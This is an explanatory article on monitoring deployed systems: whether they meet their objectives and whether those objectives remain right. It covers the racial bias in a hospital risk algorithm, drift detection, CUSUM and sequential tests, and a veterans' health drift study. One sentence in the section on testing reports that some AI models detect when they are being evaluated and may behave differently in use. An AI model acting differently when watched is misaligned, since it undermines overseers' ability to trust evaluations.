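# Monitoring whether deployed systems meet their objectives and whether those objectives are still right

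## Two questions to ask of a system in use

Continuous monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while people are using it, so that its operators can notice and correct problems. Hospitals monitor software that warns when patients are deteriorating, governments monitor benefits programmes, and companies monitor chatbots. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" to mean any type of measurement from the moment a system is at least partly in operation.

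An organisation can ask whether a system in use achieves its objectives and whether those objectives are still right. People who evaluate development aid treat these as separate official criteria. *Understanding the six criteria*, guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which a project achieves its objectives. It defines "relevance" as the extent to which those objectives respond to people's needs and continue to do so if circumstances change. Under this guidance, a project can be delivered effectively without being relevant.

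An *achievement check* examines whether a system meets its objective, taking that objective as given. An *objective review* examines whether the objective, or the purpose behind it, is still right. Much monitoring is achievement checking. Rao and colleagues sort the field into six categories. One of these, functionality, covers whether a system continues "to work as intended", but not whether the intention is still right. Another, large-scale impacts, is closer to an objective review because it covers whether a system promotes human flourishing. Rao and colleagues list the lack of agreed metrics for such benefits among the field's unsolved problems.

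### From purpose to indicator

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. Unusually, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs and outputs, what its developers had trained it to predict, and how healthy nearly 50,000 patients turned out to be. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

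The *purpose* of a system is the result people want from deploying it. Here, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the programmes aim to prevent serious complications, and so reduce costs and leave patients more satisfied. Developers can't train software on a statement like that, so they have to restate it as an *objective*, a definite target that they build the system to meet and judge it against.

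The hospital wants to reach the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how each patient would fare with the extra care and without it, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, since health has many dimensions and no single scale. Insurance claims record spending precisely, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. That prediction is the objective, and spending is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that people cannot measure.

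An *indicator* is a quantity that the operators record regularly to see whether the system is meeting its objective, such as the gap between predicted and actual spending. An *outcome* is what happens to people after the system acts. When the algorithm outputs a risk score for a patient with diabetes, the outcome is whether that patient stays well or ends up in an emergency department.

Data scientists call turning a vague concept into a variable "problem formulation". Obermeyer and colleagues think the choice of variable is perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm. An indicator such as the spending gap cannot test that choice, because anyone using the indicator has already assumed that the variable is the right one.

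### Three ways to fail

The algorithm did well by its own indicator, and an analyst watching that indicator would have seen no sign of racial bias. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic identification, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. The system used spending as a proxy for health, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that may include trouble getting to a clinic, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treated them. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing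 healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the product, replied that the study had confirmed its cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", Government Technology reported. The system did meet its objective of predicting cost, but that objective did not serve the system's purpose.

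That is one of three failures that are easy to confuse. They look like this on a dashboard that tracks only the system's own objective:

| Failure | In the hospital programme | On the dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system misses its objective | Predicted spending stops matching actual spending | Indicators get worse, once the spending data arrive |
| The objective misses the purpose | Predictions of spending are accurate, but healthier patients get places ahead of sicker ones | Every indicator can look good |
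| The purpose is wrong | The hospital enrols exactly the patients it wants to reach, when what its patients most need is something else, such as transport to a clinic | Every indicator can look good |

The hospital could detect the middle failure by adding an indicator of health, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they linked risk scores to diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. But no indicator of how well the programme picks its patients would reveal that its purpose is mistaken.

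Which failure an organisation has depends on what it says the purpose is. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the programme exists at least partly to reduce costs. A manager who cared only about costs could say that predicting them serves that purpose well enough, and a critic would then have to challenge the purpose itself. But total cost was an imperfect target even for that manager. These programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A forecast of avoidable spending, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, might have served the manager better than a forecast of all spending.

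Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Optum said the cost model was one of many elements in the choice of patients, and the doctor's expertise was the most important. This is a reasonable point about what to evaluate, since the system in use includes doctors as well as software. But the study had looked at the doctors, and they corrected only a small part of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random from each band of risk scores, in the same proportions as the real enrolment, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been chosen.

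### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) drew a closely related distinction in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. He argues that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors. A thermostat that switches the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit corrects errors without anyone questioning that setting. Argyris calls this *single-loop learning*. In *double-loop learning*, the organisation also questions the objectives and policies that define what counts as an error, as if the thermostat could question its setting.

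Argyris held that the overwhelming majority of learning in organisations is single-loop, and that information systems, quality control and even audits of quality control are designed to serve it. He attributed this partly to the different information that managers use. Local managers know particular cases and the processes behind them, while senior managers have many units to compare and so need abstract figures that record only the results of those processes. If he is right, the people with the authority to change an objective tend to work from the data least likely to show that it is wrong.

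Argyris gives the example of a large newspaper whose top managers competed bitterly with one another and hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the conflict. A year after they got both, some errors had disappeared, but the new system had made the harder ones more difficult to see. A single anecdote from a consultant who had predicted the result is not enough to support Argyris's larger claim that organisations actively resist double-loop learning. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an organisation that has just installed good indicators has a new reason to believe that all is well.

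Double-loop learning can question an objective without questioning the purpose behind it. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991) imagines a thermostat that could ask, "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then look for a temperature that would heat the room more economically. That thermostat would reconsider its objective but keep its purpose, which is to heat the room. A review of objectives also has to be able to consider whether the room still needs heating, since perhaps nobody works there any more.

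### Verification and validation

Engineers draw a similar distinction between *verification* and *validation*. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Software engineers often express the difference as two questions, which appear in lecture slides from UC Irvine: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The slides also give a formal definition of validation, credited to a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, which is narrower than the second question. It requires only that finished software comply with its requirements, even if those requirements are mistaken.

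Some products pass verification and then fail validation. To prevent this, NASA's *Product Validation* recommends writing down early how people will operate the product and continuing to talk to the people who will use it. Verifying the hospital algorithm would establish that it predicts spending within some agreed margin, while validating it would establish that it finds the patients who need the care.

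Verification is close to single-loop learning and validation to double-loop learning, but the match is not exact. Validation compares a product with what NASA calls "baselined" stakeholder expectations, the needs, goals and objectives that a project agreed and recorded at an earlier stage. It can therefore show that a specification fails to meet the recorded need, but not that people recorded the need wrongly or no longer have it. In double-loop learning, people can also question the baseline itself.

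NASA and Argyris also differ in timing. NASA wants engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product, but mostly during design, when changes are cheap, and expects them to resolve problems before delivery. Argyris was writing about organisations that are already running.

### Monitoring, testing and audit

Testing a system before release is valuable, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why a good result may not carry over into use. Testers mostly work in controlled environments that lack the variety of real users and requests. AI systems typically give different outputs when the same input is repeated. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

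An audit is an examination at a chosen date, against chosen criteria, and often goes deeper than routine measurement can. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, auditors of an AI system should find out whether it produces results consistent with the programme's objectives, who chose its metrics and why, and whether those metrics fit the programme's goals. The hospital study was in effect an outside audit. The researchers found what the spending figures had hidden because they used data that the algorithm's developers had not used to judge it. But the results did not appear until October 2019, years after the 2013 to 2015 period that the patient data covered.

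Continuous monitoring is somewhat less thorough than an audit but more frequent. Operators repeat a small set of measurements so that they notice changes soon after they happen, and they can use what they learn to design better tests for the next version. GAO's framework covers both questions. According to a summary by the security news site HSToday, continuous monitoring of performance includes setting an acceptable range for *drift*, which is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how they relate to what it predicts. A separate practice is to assess whether the system is still useful enough to keep or expand. A GAO official told AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, that someone must be responsible for stopping a model that is "no longer appropriate or successful". Whoever is responsible needs evidence on both points, because a successful model can still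 be inappropriate.

### How a good objective goes bad

Changing circumstances are the most obvious reason an objective stops being right. The OECD cites outbreaks of conflict and shifts in policy or the economy, and asks evaluators to look at how a project responded throughout its life as well as at its start and end. Sometimes managers change the objective but don't record why. Evaluators then have to reconstruct the decision from old documents and interviews before they can say what the project should have achieved.

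A system can meet its objective and still break the law, and this can come to light without any change in the law. After the hospital study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that such discriminatory results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, so showing that it predicted costs accurately would not have been enough.

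Users change as well. A shop might deploy a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and find a year later that customers are asking it for advice about their debts. The short, quick answers that suited the original users could harm the new ones, even if the shop's dashboard shows the best average response time so far.

New knowledge can discredit a widely accepted objective. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted it. After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At a given risk score, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined predicted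 health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The old objective had probably never fitted the purpose, but this became known only when somebody checked.

Finally, a system can change the conditions its objective describes. If the care programme works, the patients it helps have fewer crises and their hospital bills fall. The algorithm bases each forecast on the previous year's claims, so it may then rank those patients lower, and the hospital may withdraw the care that was keeping them well. The same effect can mislead anyone who checks the scores, since a patient who scored high and then stayed healthy because of the programme looks like a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several analyses to rule out a large effect of this kind before they trusted their health data. Only 1.3% of their observations came from enrolled patients. The problem is harder to dismiss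 when a system acts on most of the people it scores.

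## Detecting a change in performance

In an achievement check, operators measure how well the system performs while they are satisfied with it, and keep that figure as a baseline. They decide how large a drop in performance would make them act. Then they collect new cases, test whether performance has fallen by more than that amount, and raise an alarm if it has. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but the data are usually harder to get, because operators can score a system only against the *ground truth*, the correct answer for each case, which they often learn late or never.

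### The baseline and the tolerance

Developers usually calculate the baseline from labelled cases (those with known ground truth) that they kept out of the training data. The result is only an estimate. If a model gets 40 of 400 labelled cases wrong, its measured error rate is 10%, but its true rate could easily be 7% or 13%. A hospital with that baseline cannot reliably detect a rise of two percentage points, however many cases it collects later.

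The smallest change that matters is called the tolerance. Let R₀ be the model's average error in the baseline period and R₁ its average error now. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, want an alarm only when there is good evidence that

R₁ > R₀ + ε

where ε is the tolerance. They treat any smaller rise as benign, since an unnecessary alarm costs money and delay.

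Operators can also set a fixed floor for performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing against both the floor and a tolerated drop from the starting level. The two tests can disagree. A model whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 88% exceeds a five-point tolerance but stays above an 80% floor. A model that has always been 78% accurate falls below that floor even though it has not deteriorated. No statistical method supplies the tolerance or the floor, so somebody who knows the work has to say how much extra error would do real harm.

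The operators also have to pick the right quantity to track. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Its AUROC, a common measure of the chance that a model scores an admitted patient higher than one who was not admitted, was 0.860 on the 2016–2017 training data and averaged 0.875 over six simulated years of use, which suggests an improvement. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is optimistic because models fit their own training data well. Even so, a manager who used the model to plan beds would have needed to track the bed error, because the AUROC would have been reassuring throughout.

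### Two kinds of drift

A system tries to predict the true answer, Y, from its inputs, X. P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is given a particular input. Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone *covariate shift* and a change in P(Y|X) alone *concept drift*.

Suppose a triage model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients, and a fifth of patients are older, so its overall accuracy is 92%. If a retirement village opens nearby and the share of older patients rises to half, overall accuracy falls to 87.5%, although the model is as accurate as before within each age group. If instead the age mix stays the same but a new illness affects older people in a way the model never learned, and its accuracy for them drops to 60%, overall accuracy falls to 88%. The two drops look nearly identical on a dashboard of overall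 accuracy, and tracking patients' ages would reveal only the first change.

If both happen together, accuracy falls to 77.5%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits such a fall into two parts. The first is the loss found by applying the old error rates to the new mix of patients, which is 4.5 points here. The remaining 10 points come from the change in the error rates.

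Dolin and colleagues add *label shift*, in which conditions become more or less common but each looks the same as before, as when flu cases rise in winter. Real changes seldom fit just one type. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an epidemic can change both how many people have a disease and, through mutations and vaccines, what its symptoms are. They think alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring methods, gives a mild shift towards young adult patients as a benign example. Its harmful examples are a much older population and a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

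The word "drift" has more than one meaning. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's Directorate of Health, uses "model drift" to mean the decline in performance itself. But inputs can also drift without performance declining, so detecting input drift is not enough to show that a system is performing worse.

### Testing for drift

Dolin and colleagues propose treating each of these questions as a *two-sample test*. The analyst takes one batch of cases from before deployment and one from after, and calculates a number T that grows with the difference between them. If T exceeds a critical value it would seldom reach by chance, the analyst concludes that something has changed. For a single variable such as age, T can be the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For many variables, the analyst can use the Friedman–Rafsky test, which links every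 case to near neighbours in a tree and counts the links that join the two batches. Few such links mean that the batches occupy different regions.

Testing for covariate shift requires no ground truth, because the analyst compares only the inputs and other clinical variables. Concept drift is harder to detect because standard two-sample tests cannot compare conditional distributions such as P(Y|X) directly. Dolin and colleagues instead test first for label shift. If they find none, they compare whole records, each made up of the inputs and the ground truth. If the inputs have not changed, any difference between the records must come from a change in how the ground truth depends on the inputs. The procedure cannot separate several changes that happen at once, which Dolin and colleagues list as an open problem.

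After finding a shift, they test whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance. This order makes most sense when labels are scarce, because a test that needs only inputs can show when labels are worth collecting. An operator who gets plenty of labels quickly could test performance directly, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

Dolin and colleagues want these tests to replace clinicians' reviews of average performance, which they describe as manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. By the time clinicians notice a decline, they argue, patients may already have been harmed, and average performance can look good even when a system performs badly for one group of patients. A statistical test also has a stated rate of false alarms, whereas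 the error rates of an informal review are unknown.

This position paper relies mainly on reasoning rather than on a trial comparing tests with reviewers. The tests assume that the cases within each batch are independent, which is doubtful when the same patients keep returning, and they lose power when there are many variables. Clinicians can also notice a kind of error that nobody thought to measure. Helsedirektoratet recommends both tracking accuracy and having staff report errors and misuse, which seems the better policy.

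### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Comparing two batches is a poor way to follow a system from week to week. Factories have long used control charts for this, and hospitals have adopted them. The operator plots each batch's error rate and investigates any point outside limits set at

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the long-run rate and n is the number of cases in the batch. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an NHS trust in London, works through 20 days of data in which 1,268 of 1,893 items were defective, an average of 67%. The upper limit moves between about 80% and 83% because staff checked different numbers of items each day.

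If a system has a baseline error rate of 10% and its operators label 20 cases a week, the chart's upper limit is 30.1%, so they investigate only if at least seven of the 20 are wrong. If the true error rate rises to 15%, that happens in about one week in 45, so they would wait most of a year, on average, for an alarm. The chart is this slow because it uses each week's results separately, so a month of slightly high error rates doesn't trigger an alarm.

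The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, credit the original method to E. S. Page in 1954 and use this form of it:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), starting from S₀ = 0

Here Wₜ is the score for case number t, and the operators raise an alarm when the sum S reaches a threshold h. Let p₀ be the baseline error rate and p₁ the rate they want to detect. The score is then

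- ln(p₁/p₀) if the system was wrong
- ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it was right.

Each result's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability at the bad rate to its probability at the good rate. Of all scores with the same average time to a false alarm, these give the shortest average time to a true alarm.

For a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, a wrong answer adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 to the sum and a right answer adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057. Starting from zero, one wrong answer takes the sum to 0.405, a right answer brings it down to 0.348, and two more wrong ones take it to 1.159. About seven right answers cancel one wrong one, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero at the baseline rate, where there are nine right answers for every wrong one, but climbs at the worse rate, where there are fewer than six.

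Suppose that the alarm is at h = 4. When the sum gets there, the cases since it last stood at zero are at least 55 times as likely at a 15% error rate as at 10%. At 15% the average gain per case is

0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122

and 4/0.0122 is about 330 labelled cases. At 20 labels a week that is more than 16 weeks. The true average is somewhat shorter, near 260 cases or 13 weeks, because the sum can never go below zero and so a lucky run of right answers cannot build up a debt that later errors have to pay off.

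If the system handles 1,000 people a week, it will have handled about 13,000 by then, and 650 of them will have received a wrong answer that they would not have received before the change. With 100 labels a week instead of 20, the operators would detect the change in under three weeks. Collecting more labels is often the cheapest way to speed up monitoring.

Even when nothing is wrong, chance will take the sum to 4 about once in 5,400 cases, or once in five years at 20 cases a week. The simpler control chart gives a false alarm only about once in eight years, but raising the CUSUM threshold to 4.4 would match that and delay detection by less than two more weeks. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) suggests first deciding how often a false alarm would be acceptable, such as once in five years for each hospital, and then choosing the threshold to fit.

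A higher threshold can delay the detection of a shift or prevent it. In a test reported by *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, researchers inserted a known shift into 48 runs of data. Doubling the CUSUM threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also lengthened the median delay from zero to two time windows and reduced the number of runs in which they detected the shift from 41 to 38.

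The same rule works on inputs, which operators can monitor without labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) replaces the logarithmic scores with the amount by which each value exceeds its usual mean plus a small allowance, commonly half a standard deviation.

A CUSUM can mislead when the mix of cases changes. Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where the trainee surgeons looked substantially better than their colleagues on the unadjusted chart. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients had died within 30 days, against 6.6% overall. But the trainees had the easy cases, and if an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on that surgeon's record. Steiner and colleagues therefore made the scores depend on each patient's risk before surgery. The death of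 a patient in the lowest-risk group adds 0.67 to the sum, while the death of a much sicker patient might add 0.26. The operators of a prediction model can adjust in the same way for cases they know to be difficult, so that they don't mistake a covariate shift for a decline in the model's performance.

### Looking at the data every week

An ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. An analyst who runs a separate test on each week's data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). If each test includes all the data so far, the tests overlap and the risk grows more slowly, but it still exceeds 5% and keeps rising. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that this is too conservative, because it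 ignores the overlap and so makes real declines harder to detect.

They use a sequential test instead. It stays valid whenever the analyst looks and whenever the analyst decides to stop. From the baseline cases they calculate U, an upper limit on the model's original error rate. After each new labelled case they calculate Lₜ, a lower limit on its average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm the first time that

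Lₜ > U + ε.

Lₜ is set low enough to hold at every moment at once with a stated probability, whereas an ordinary confidence limit holds with that probability at one moment. If the true error rate never exceeds the tolerance, the chance that the analyst will ever raise an alarm is at most a chosen figure, such as 5%.

An analyst can check for a high error rate as often as they like and still limit the chance of a false alarm. The method works like a game in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each case that the error rate is too high, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if it is not. If the rate is not too high, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. An analyst who waits for that total before raising an alarm therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of raising a false one. The limits that Podkopaev and Ramdas use come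 from the mathematics of such games and require only that the error measure has a maximum and a minimum.

The test is slow to react when a system fails after a long period of good performance, because Lₜ tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose a model runs for 100 weeks at 10% errors and then jumps to 15%, with a tolerance of two percentage points. The average takes another 67 weeks to pass 12%, even if every true answer is known. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. People judge this procedure, like a CUSUM, by its average time to a false alarm and its average delay. It is probably the better choice for a system that will run for many years, since an occasional false alarm is tolerable and a long delay may not be.

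### When the ground truth is late or missing

All of these methods need labels, so they cannot raise an alarm until the labels arrive. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The true outcome was known after one to three days for a model that predicted transfers to intensive care, and after two to eight weeks for a diagnostic system. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a longer delay for loans, with 12 to 36 months passing before a lender learns whether a borrower has repaid.

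Operators can substitute an earlier event for the one they care about, such as hospital readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes add noise and may become less reliable over time. Labels can also mislead if the system's alerts change what happens to patients.

Another approach is to pay experts to label a few cases and have a second model label the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the experts' labels to correct the error rate estimated from the second model's labels. Suppose that, according to the second model's labels on 5,000 cases, the system is wrong 8% of the time. On 200 other cases that experts have checked, the second model's labels give an error rate of 9% and the experts' labels give 13%. The second model's labels therefore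 appear to underestimate the error rate by four points, so the corrected estimate is 12%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes it noisier. The paper then applies a sequential test to the corrected figures, which can often raise an alarm sooner than using the expert labels alone. The experts' cases have to be a random sample of current ones, because the correction would be wrong if, for example, a hospital checked only the cases that looked suspicious.

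Without new labels, an estimate of accuracy must rest on an assumption. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the task as infeasible otherwise. One common assumption is that P(Y|X) has not changed. The analyst can then recalculate accuracy on old labelled cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become common. For the triage model, this gives the correct figure of 87.5% after the retirement village opens. If the new illness also arrives, true accuracy falls to 77.5%, but the estimate stays at 87.5%.

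Alternatively, the analyst can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that assumptions of this kind are difficult to validate, and Kopanitsa's results suggest that they may fail just when operators need them. In two of the four systems, calibration deteriorated within six months of deployment while the AUROC hardly moved. One of them had a calibration slope of 1.01 before deployment (1 is ideal), 0.88 in its first six months, and 0.71 on average after that, although nobody had changed the model.

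Solozobov demonstrates that label-free monitors cannot detect a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and applied four such monitors to 1.37 million loans made up to 2018, tracking the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence. In one scenario, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome of up to a quarter of the loans in each year and left the inputs alone. The monitors' readings did not change at all. Anything calculated from the inputs alone stays the same when the inputs do, so a more sophisticated monitor of the same kind would not help.

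The unaltered data had the opposite problem, because the inputs had drifted past the alarm level by 2009 and the combined rating was "critical" every year from 2011. Borrowers and lending standards had changed, but a lender learns little from an alarm that stays on every year. Solozobov notes that this was a stress test with one unchanging model, which a lender would normally retrain. Periodic samples of labelled cases are necessary in either situation.

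Missing and late data can give early warning of a decline in performance. Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more inputs were missing and as data arrived later, and that both were much more closely associated with the decline than changes in patient demographics were. For example, if a nurse starts entering blood pressure an hour later than before, the information available to the model changes even though the patients are the same. The evidence comes from four anonymous systems in one organisation and shows only association. But a hospital can see missing and late data immediately, and would want to fix them anyway.

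### Failures that an average hides

In the triage example, the new illness lowered accuracy by 20 points for older patients but by only four points on average. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied a readmission model trained at an academic hospital to patients at a hospital serving poorer communities. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients.

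An analyst who searches enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. Singh and colleagues guard against this by having experts specify beforehand the smallest group and the smallest decline worth finding. They then use part of the data to search for a suspect group and the rest to test whether its decline is real. In the readmission study, they traced the decline to one variable, the number of visits to the emergency department, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After they corrected the extraction, the part of the decline due to covariate shift was no longer significant in any group. An operator who had seen only the 6.1% might have retrained the whole model instead of correcting the extraction.

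Dolin and colleagues suggest another test for the same purpose. They mark each prediction as right or wrong, then compare the combinations of inputs and marks from before deployment with those from after it. This can reveal that errors have moved into one group even if the total number of errors is unchanged.

A simpler method is to run a separate CUSUM for each group. Suppose that, in the earlier system with a 10% error rate and 20 labels a week, the error rate in one tenth of cases jumps to 40%. The overall rate rises only to 13%, and the CUSUM for the whole system takes about half a year to reach 4. A CUSUM for the affected group alone takes about 16 weeks, although it receives only two labels a week. Dividing all cases into ten such groups hardly changes the total number of false alarms, because each case still counts in only one CUSUM. But if the operators also divide the same cases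 by sex, ward and language, each case counts in several CUSUMs and false alarms multiply.

### Drift in a veterans' health programme

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate which of more than five million veterans are likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. It was trained on data from 2016 and went into use in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the algorithm's scores for every December from 2016 to 2020, using the original coefficients, and compared them with hospitalisations and deaths by the following March. They used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. Veterans in the top tenth of scores counted as high-risk.

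| Share of all veterans, unless stated | December 2016 scores | December 2020 scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitalised or died within 90 days | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| High-risk, and it happened | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| High-risk, and it did not happen | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Correct classifications (accuracy) | 89.87% | 89.87% |
| Share of high-risk veterans to whom it happened | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Accuracy was identical to two decimal places, but it was a nearly useless indicator, since a program that never classed anybody as high-risk would have scored 96% in 2016. The share of veterans classed as high-risk who went on to be hospitalised or die fell by four percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change in the false-positive rate produced 18,288 additional false positives. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Much of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when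 hospital admissions, clinic visits and laboratory tests all shifted.

The table suggests that the algorithm had not become worse at recognising sick people, since in both years it identified about 48% of the veterans who were later hospitalised or died. It always puts a tenth of veterans in the high-risk group, so when fewer people are hospitalised, more of that group must be false positives. If it had identified the same proportion in 2020 as in 2016, the bottom row would still have fallen to about 14.4%. Some veterans may also have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic while being just as ill, in which case the meaning of the ground truth had changed. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted, the drift did not shrink, which fits this explanation. They did find that the algorithm's probabilities had become unreliable for the veterans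 at highest risk.

The administration also uses the scores in a quality measure, the proportion of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Between 2018 and 2020 that proportion barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. Among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

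## Finding out whether the system caused the outcome

Hospitalisations and deaths among the veterans were less common in the winter of 2020–21 than in the winter of 2016–17. The Veterans Health Administration began using its algorithm between those dates, but the pandemic was keeping people out of hospital in the second winter. Nobody can tell from the trend alone how much of the fall, if any, the algorithm caused.

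Outcomes can also improve because of how a programme picks its patients. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of going into hospital in any year, purely by luck. A hospital enrols the 300 who went in last year. About 90 of them will go in this year, a fall of 70%, even if the programme has no effect. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. *Digital health tools and point solutions*, a paper on measuring health programmes, warns that vendors may overstate their savings in this way. For example, a vendor might enrol people who have just had heart attacks and compare their costs after enrolment with their costs in the year before it.

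The Camden Coalition in New Jersey gives intensive help to people who have been in hospital at least twice in the past six months. A randomised trial with 800 patients found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that patients who took part more had fewer readmissions. They suggest that the original comparison, between everyone offered help and everyone not offered it, can miss real benefits. That is possible, but staff often failed to complete the planned visits because patients had no stable home or telephone, and such patients may return to hospital more often anyway. The original comparison is safer because the offer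 was made at random.

### Observed outcome minus counterfactual

The effect of a system is the observed outcome minus the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had the organisation not used the system, or used it differently. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with the system and Y(0) the outcome without it, the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

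where E means the average over everyone concerned. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so analysts have to estimate the missing one from other people or other times.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the usual conditions for finding out whether a system caused an outcome. One person's outcome must not depend on what other people receive (*no interference*). Every type of person must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated (*overlap*). Among people who look the same in the records, those who get the treatment must not differ systematically from those who don't (*unconfoundedness*). Randomisation satisfies the last two conditions but does not prevent interference.

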